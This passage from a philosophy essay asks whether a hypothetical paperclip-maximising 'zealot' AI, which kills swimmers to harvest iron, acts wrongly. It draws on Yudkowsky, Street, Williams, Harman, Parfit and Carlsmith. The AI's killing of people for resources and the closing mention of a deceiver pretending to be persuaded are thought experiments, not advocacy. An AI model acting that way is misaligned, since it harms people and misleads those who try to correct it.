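Realists have a harder time explaining how anyone came to know the moral truth. Chappell's *Knowing What Matters* sets out a challenge from Sharon Street, who points out that natural causes shaped our moral intuitions. If moral facts have no effect on events, those causes were not steering us towards the facts, and it would be a striking coincidence if we had arrived at them. The zealot got its ideals from its makers' mistakes, but it could reply that we got ours from our ancestors' success in breeding.

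Realists often answer that nobody can defend a basic faculty without relying on it. For example, we check our memories against other memories, and we don't conclude from this that we know nothing about the past. This is a fair reply to a general sceptic, but it helps less against the zealot, which can rely on its own intuitions and find them just as trustworthy. The realist has to say that we were lucky in our starting point and the zealot was not, and she can't prove this to the zealot.

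### Yudkowsky's fixed standard

Yudkowsky tried to keep much of our ordinary talk about right and wrong without supposing that moral facts exist independently of human minds. In a 2008 essay, *The Meaning of Right*, he describes a simple planning machine whose purpose is to save children. A child is tied to a railway track, and pressing a button would pull a string, which would flip a switch and stop the train. The machine labels any event that leads to the child's survival. It labels flipping the switch, then pulling the string, then pressing the button, and so it presses the button. We could translate its label as "leads to a child living".

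Yudkowsky thinks the human word "right" stands for something of the same kind but much larger. It covers whether anyone died, whether people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and a great deal that nobody could write down. It also covers arguments that would change our minds if we heard them.

Whether an act meets this standard is a matter of fact. To show how that could be so, Yudkowsky imagines a mind that looks at a group of objects and immediately sees the remainder when their number is divided by five. A group of seventeen looks "two-ish" to it. The objects aren't labelled with the remainder, but anyone who thought it was three would be mistaken.

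The standard is also fixed. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a pill that would make you want to kill people. If "right" meant "whatever the speaker wants", taking the pill would seem to make killing right. Yudkowsky says that killing would still be wrong. When you judge that situation now, you use "right" with its present meaning, which refers to a standard based on whether anyone died, not on what you would want after the pill. The zealot's killings are likewise wrong by our standard, whatever the zealot wants.

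A careful relativist could say much the same by defining "right" as what the speaker's actual present standards permit. The zealot could likewise say that even if a pill made it care about drowning people, leaving iron in a river would still be wrong. Nothing in Yudkowsky's account would give a neutral observer reason to favour one claim over the other. He accepts this, and says that people who hoped for a morality binding on every possible mind will have to do without it, since no argument could persuade all minds.

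A moral realist can agree with Yudkowsky that some minds would never accept a moral argument, just as some would never accept a proof that there is no largest prime number. Yudkowsky differs from realists in also holding that such a mind need not be making a mistake. He says that a machine that maximises paperclips and one that maximises pencils are not disagreeing about anything, because disagreement needs a common subject and no bare "should" remains once each machine's own criterion is removed.

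### Bob and Sally

Richard Chappell objected that on this account humans would not disagree with one another either. Suppose Bob says that abortion is wrong and Sally says that it isn't. If Bob's claim is true as long as his morality prohibits abortion, Sally can accept it and add that her morality allows abortion. But people like Bob and Sally do disagree, so Chappell concluded that Yudkowsky was not analysing morality.

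Yudkowsky replied that Bob can be wrong about what his own morality prohibits, because it is more like a short program with an enormous output than a list Bob could read out. As an example of such a program, Yudkowsky mentioned a machine with only six states and two symbols that writes more than 10<sup>1439</sup> ones before it stops. Bob might have false beliefs about what a fetus can feel, he might have drawn his idea of a person from a confused theory of consciousness, or he might have rejected his religious upbringing without noticing that it still sways him. In each case, Sally can tell him that he has misjudged something they were both talking about.

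Bob and Sally are talking about the same thing only if their moralities, fully worked out, are close enough. Yudkowsky expects that people's moralities usually are, because humans have similar brains. He says that if Bob and Sally turned out to differ in a way that no fact or argument could resolve, they would both have been mistaken in thinking that they disagreed. He warns against drawing that conclusion about other people too quickly. Even a psychopath shares our standard if, when fully informed, he would take a pill that made him care about others.

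This reply explains moral error well, and therefore most everyday moral argument. But it has the strange consequence that Bob and Sally might argue for thirty years and understand each other perfectly without actually disagreeing, if their brains differed in some way that neither could detect.

### Moral Twin Earth

Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons had already used this kind of consequence to object to a different theory. Some realists hold that moral words get their meaning in the same way as "water". The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, and people call it "water". When one of them says "water is not H<sub>2</sub>O", her statement is true of the liquid her word refers to and doesn't contradict anyone on Earth. *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) gives the example that "right" might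 similarly refer to whatever natural property of actions governs our praise and blame.

Horgan and Timmons imagine Martians whose society is much like ours. In their example, humans who thought everything through perfectly would all come to judge acts by their consequences, while Martians who did the same would all come to believe in duties that hold whatever the consequences. If the theory is right, the human and Martian words for "wrong" would refer to different properties, so a human who said it was wrong to keep a promise at the cost of two lives would not be contradicting a Martian who said it was not wrong.

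Horgan and Timmons don't find this credible. They think that if the two species met, they would translate each other's moral words and argue about how to behave. They call the theory chauvinistic because it builds human standards into the meaning of a word that others could share. They also don't believe that all humans would converge on one moral theory. Putnam and his colleague Robert Nozick disagreed about whether a government may tax people to pay for welfare, and neither seemed to have overlooked a fact or an argument. If they had different standards, the theory implies that they were not disagreeing about welfare.

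Horgan and Timmons were attacking realists such as Richard Boyd and David Brink, but Yudkowsky's account also ties the meaning of "right" to human standards. According to *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, defenders of such theories usually either explain away the intuition that humans and Martians disagree or revise their account of moral language to make room for it. One revision uses what C. L. Stevenson called disagreement in attitude. If you want to eat at one restaurant and your sister wants to eat at another, you disagree about what to do, even if you have no conflicting beliefs about the food. Humans and Martians could disagree in this way whatever their words refer to.

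But two parties can be in conflict without having an argument, as a farmer and a fox are over hens. Humans and Martians can argue because each can offer considerations that the other might accept. By that test, Yudkowsky's verdict is right about the fixed machine. It would produce a sentence about rightness only to get iron, so it is in conflict with the swimmers' families but does not disagree with them.

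The zealot is a harder case. Like us, it uses "right" to criticise itself and to condemn others, in its case people who use staples. It would also accept the truism that one ought not to do what is wrong. But it would agree with hardly any of our particular verdicts, whereas the Martians would agree with most of them. Someone whose beliefs about beavers are nearly all false may not be thinking about beavers, and similarly the zealot may not be thinking about morality. Horgan and Timmons acknowledge that truisms alone do not settle what a moral word refers to. If the zealot can at least follow an argument about whether the swimmers' deaths were justified, it seems better to say that it has terrible moral views than that it has none.

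### Whether the zealot has a reason to stop

Suppose the families are right that the killings were wrong. Bernard Williams's essay *Internal and external reasons* casts doubt on whether this must give the zealot a reason to stop. On his view, a person has a reason to do something only if she could decide to do it by reasoning soundly from motivations she already has. Unlike motivational internalism, this is a claim about reasons rather than moral judgements.

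Williams thought that a person's reasons depend on more than what they feel like doing. In his best-known example, a man wants a gin and tonic and has a bottle that he thinks contains gin but that actually contains petrol. He thinks he has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, but he has none, because he would not want to if he knew the facts. Besides desires, Williams counted such things as loyalties, emotional reactions and long-term projects among a person's motivations. Deliberation can also be imaginative, and may lead someone to a motive she had never expected to have.

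Williams argued for this from the premise that if something is a reason for a person, it must be possible for her to act because of it. He borrowed a character from Henry James, Owen Wingrave, whose family insist that he has a reason to join the army because his ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. If nothing he cares about could lead him to enlist, it is hard to see what his family mean by saying he has a reason to, other than that they want him to. Kant would have disagreed in the moral case, because he thought that knowing an act to be right is enough to give anyone a reason to do it, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Williams, Bernard Arthur Owen (1929–2003)* (1998) explains.

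In a later essay Williams discussed a man who treats his wife badly and doesn't care. We can call him selfish, ungrateful and brutal, but we may not be able to say truly that he has a reason to be nicer to her. So someone who accepts Williams's view can still judge the zealot harshly.

For the fixed machine, the swimmers' deaths are a reason to stop only if they will lead to fewer paperclips. Whether the zealot has a reason to stop depends on its other motives. It might enjoy watching people swim, and if thinking honestly about that enjoyment would lead it to value their lives, it already has a reason to stop. Williams would say it has no such reason if no amount of thinking would lead it to value them.

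### Visitors who care nothing for us

Harman drew a stronger conclusion in a 1975 article. He imagined intelligent beings from outer space who have no concern for human life, so they have no reason to avoid injuring us. He thought it would be odd to say that they ought not to injure us, or that it would be wrong of them to attack, because saying that someone morally ought to do something implies that he has reasons to do it. We would still fight them, and we could call them dreadful enemies.

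He was discussing only judgements about what it is right or wrong of a particular agent to do. We could still say that an attack would be terrible and ought not to happen, as we might say of an earthquake. The limit also applies to other humans, if any, who could not be moved by our reasons.

In *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*, Harman describes a similar case he used to find out whether his students were relativists. Martians who are invulnerable to our weapons land on Earth. They do not care about us and have no reason to refrain from harming us. Harman asks whether it would be wrong of them to harm people. Some students say no. Others say yes, and add that the Martians have a moral reason not to. Harman reminds them that, as he stipulated, the Martians have no reason at all. Some then withdraw the claim that harming people would be wrong. Others protest that they took him to mean no selfish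 reason, and cannot see how anyone could lack a moral one. Harman thinks this last group are not relativists.

Harman's test assumes that an act can be wrong only if the agent has a reason not to do it. Foot's example suggests that a student could reply that it would be wrong of the Martians to harm people, even though they unfortunately have no reason to care. Harman would find this odd, and it does weaken the word "wrong", because telling the Martians so would be a little like telling someone he has broken a rule of etiquette that he has no reason to follow. But the reply is not contradictory, and people say something similar when they call a man's conduct wicked and lose hope of reasoning with him.

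### The ideally coherent Caligula

Harman's visitors are indifferent to suffering, but the philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a Caligula who aims only to make others suffer as much as possible. His aims are perfectly consistent, and neither learning new facts nor reflecting further would change them. Street holds that this Caligula would have conclusive reasons to torture people.

Street reaches this conclusion because she thinks value comes from the attitudes of beings who value things. Walden contrasts her with Kantians such as Christine Korsgaard, who think anyone who reasons about what to do is committed to some moral requirements. Street denies that practical reasoning alone commits anyone to much. She thinks a person's reasons for acting depend on the values that person starts with and on what follows from them. No actual human is much like the ideally coherent Caligula. The real Caligula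 presumably cared about other things too, such as his safety and his sisters, and might have had reasons to be less cruel that he never noticed.

Many people think Street's conclusion is a good reason to reject her premises. Parfit held that if an act would cause someone agony, everyone has a reason not to do it, whatever they want. On this view, Caligula has this reason too but fails to respond to it. Parfit thought that a man who doesn't mind pain he will feel on a future Tuesday also fails to respond to a reason he has, however consistent his preferences are.

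Street defends this man too, in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). On one interpretation, his preferences change at midnight, and when Tuesday comes he regrets having arranged an agonising operation for that day. Street points out that he is then in conflict with himself, since his earlier selves acted against his Tuesday self. We may be reacting to that conflict, and not to a consistent person with unusual concerns. This weakens Parfit's example, but Caligula is harder to explain away this way, because he has no internal conflict and his victims are other people.

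According to Skorupski (2018), Parfit argued that either there are reasons that cannot be reduced to facts about desires or to anything else, or nothing matters. That seems too stark. Without such reasons, the swimmers' lives would still have mattered to the swimmers and their families, which is enough to explain most of what the families say and do. But their lives would not have mattered to the zealot's decision unless it cared about them, and Street's account can't avoid this. Parfit can say that the zealot had a reason to stop even if it didn't care, but he has no more hope than Street of persuading it.

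### The authority to say "stop"

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has asked whether subjectivism also leaves out what he calls moral authority. He imagines that you and a paperclip maximiser called Clippy both reach an empty planet. You want to build a utopia there, and Clippy wants to turn it into paperclips. Neither of you will share, so you fight. If there are no values beyond yours and Clippy's, an impartial observer would see no difference in kind between this fight and one between Clippy and a machine that wants staples.

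Carlsmith then describes a group of bored men who go looking for a homeless man and beat him for fun. He imagines coming across them and telling them to stop. He would feel entitled to give an order that they were bound to obey. He would mean more than that he wants them to stop, that they will face punishment, or that they would regret the beating if they understood themselves better.

Carlsmith points out that we would condemn the beating even if the men were making no mistake by their own standards. A subjectivist might try to show that they are making one, perhaps because they really want companionship and are looking for it in a confused way. But Carlsmith says that telling people about their mistakes is different from telling them to stop, and he uses Thomas Hobbes's distinction between counsel and command to explain this. If Bob refuses chemotherapy that he would be glad to have had,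 he may be making a terrible mistake, and you can advise him to accept it, but you are not normally entitled to order him to.

Realism does not obviously do any better. Suppose pleasure really is the only thing of value. You could correctly tell the men that they are failing to maximise it, but this would still be advice. Carlsmith observes that this simple kind of realism adds one true ranking of outcomes to a world of agents who each have their own ranking. It does not explain why the true ranking binds anyone. Consequentialists in particular find it easier to say which outcomes are better than to say what an obligation is.

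Stephen Darwall tries to explain this with what he calls the second-person standpoint. If a man is standing on your foot, you could tell him that the world would contain less pain if he moved. You could also tell him to get off, which is a demand you have the authority to make and he has to answer. Darwall thinks moral obligation consists of demands like this, which people have the standing to address to one another. His account describes authority better than a ranking of outcomes does, but it leaves open where the standing comes from and whether we would have it in relation to Clippy.

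### Norms between very different agents

Carlsmith suggests that some of this authority might come from norms that many different kinds of agent have strong reason to uphold. Agents who want paperclips and agents who want pleasure would all do badly in a world of constant war, so they have reason to commit to rules that let each pursue its own aims while respecting the others. They could perhaps find such rules by considering what they would choose if they did not know which agent they would be. You would then be speaking for these norms as well as your own values when you told the cruel men to stop. You would also be treating the men as members of a community they have let down, which you would not do with a tiger or an avalanche.

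In another essay, Carlsmith imagines a sect of humans who love paperclips. They are kind and law-abiding, but they spend their money on paperclips and fill their gardens and garages with them. Their neighbours may think this a waste, but in a liberal society it is their own business, like collecting stamps. The example suggests that a machine that kills swimmers for iron does wrong mainly by killing people and taking what belongs to them, rather than by liking paperclips. Agents who agree about almost nothing else can agree to forbid such acts. A utilitarian machine that dismantled people to build something happier would break the same norm.

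These norms presuppose less of the judge's own taste than a complaint about paperclips would, but they still presuppose some. Carlsmith does not claim that many kinds of agent would converge on a settled ethic of this sort, and he thinks being nice includes giving some weight to other agents' preferences for their own sake, which Clippy does not do.

The proposal is weakest when one side has little to gain from a truce, which is also when we would need it most. Harman made his Martians invulnerable, and an invulnerable being that cares nothing for others has little to gain. It might agree that it would have chosen peaceful rules before it knew how powerful it was going to be, but it would need some further reason to be bound by a choice it never made. The same difficulty affects people who have nothing to trade. The homeless man can offer his attackers no advantage, so if his claim on them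 rested on mutual benefit, it would be much weaker than it seems to be.

Carlsmith admits that the proposal does not capture his reaction to the beating, which feels more like God roaring in anger than an appeal to cooperative norms. He sometimes imagines learning that realism is true and realising that part of him had always known it. He does not treat the feeling as proof, and says that if realism is false, he has no interest in pretending otherwise. He thinks subjectivism may be able to explain some kinds of moral authority, but perhaps not all.

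### Verdicts that hold on every view

On all these views, the swimmers' deaths were bad for them, because they wanted to go on living. People may also defend themselves. Harman would not say that his visitors ought to spare us, but he has no objection to fighting them.

A human who says the killings were wrong can speak truly on all four accounts of truth, provided that the moral truth, if there is one, is roughly what we take it to be. The zealot's sincere denial does not change this, because on the speaker-relative account and on Yudkowsky's the zealot is talking about something else, and on the other two we can call its denial false. So we can condemn the killings without settling the dispute about realism, but only a realist can add that the zealot is mistaken regardless of anyone's standards. Someone who follows Harman in tying wrongness to reasons will call the killings a disaster,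 but will not say the zealot acted wrongly unless it had a reason to stop.

The fixed machine is blameless on either account because of how it works. For both Williams and Parfit, blame for the zealot depends on what it was capable of coming to care about or recognise. Williams would say it had a reason to spare the swimmers only if sound thinking from what it already valued could have led it to care about them. Parfit would say it had the reason regardless, but that blaming it for ignoring a reason it could not recognise would still be unfair. The families could try to find out what it was capable of by arguing with it, although a deceiver would know when to pretend they had changed its mind.
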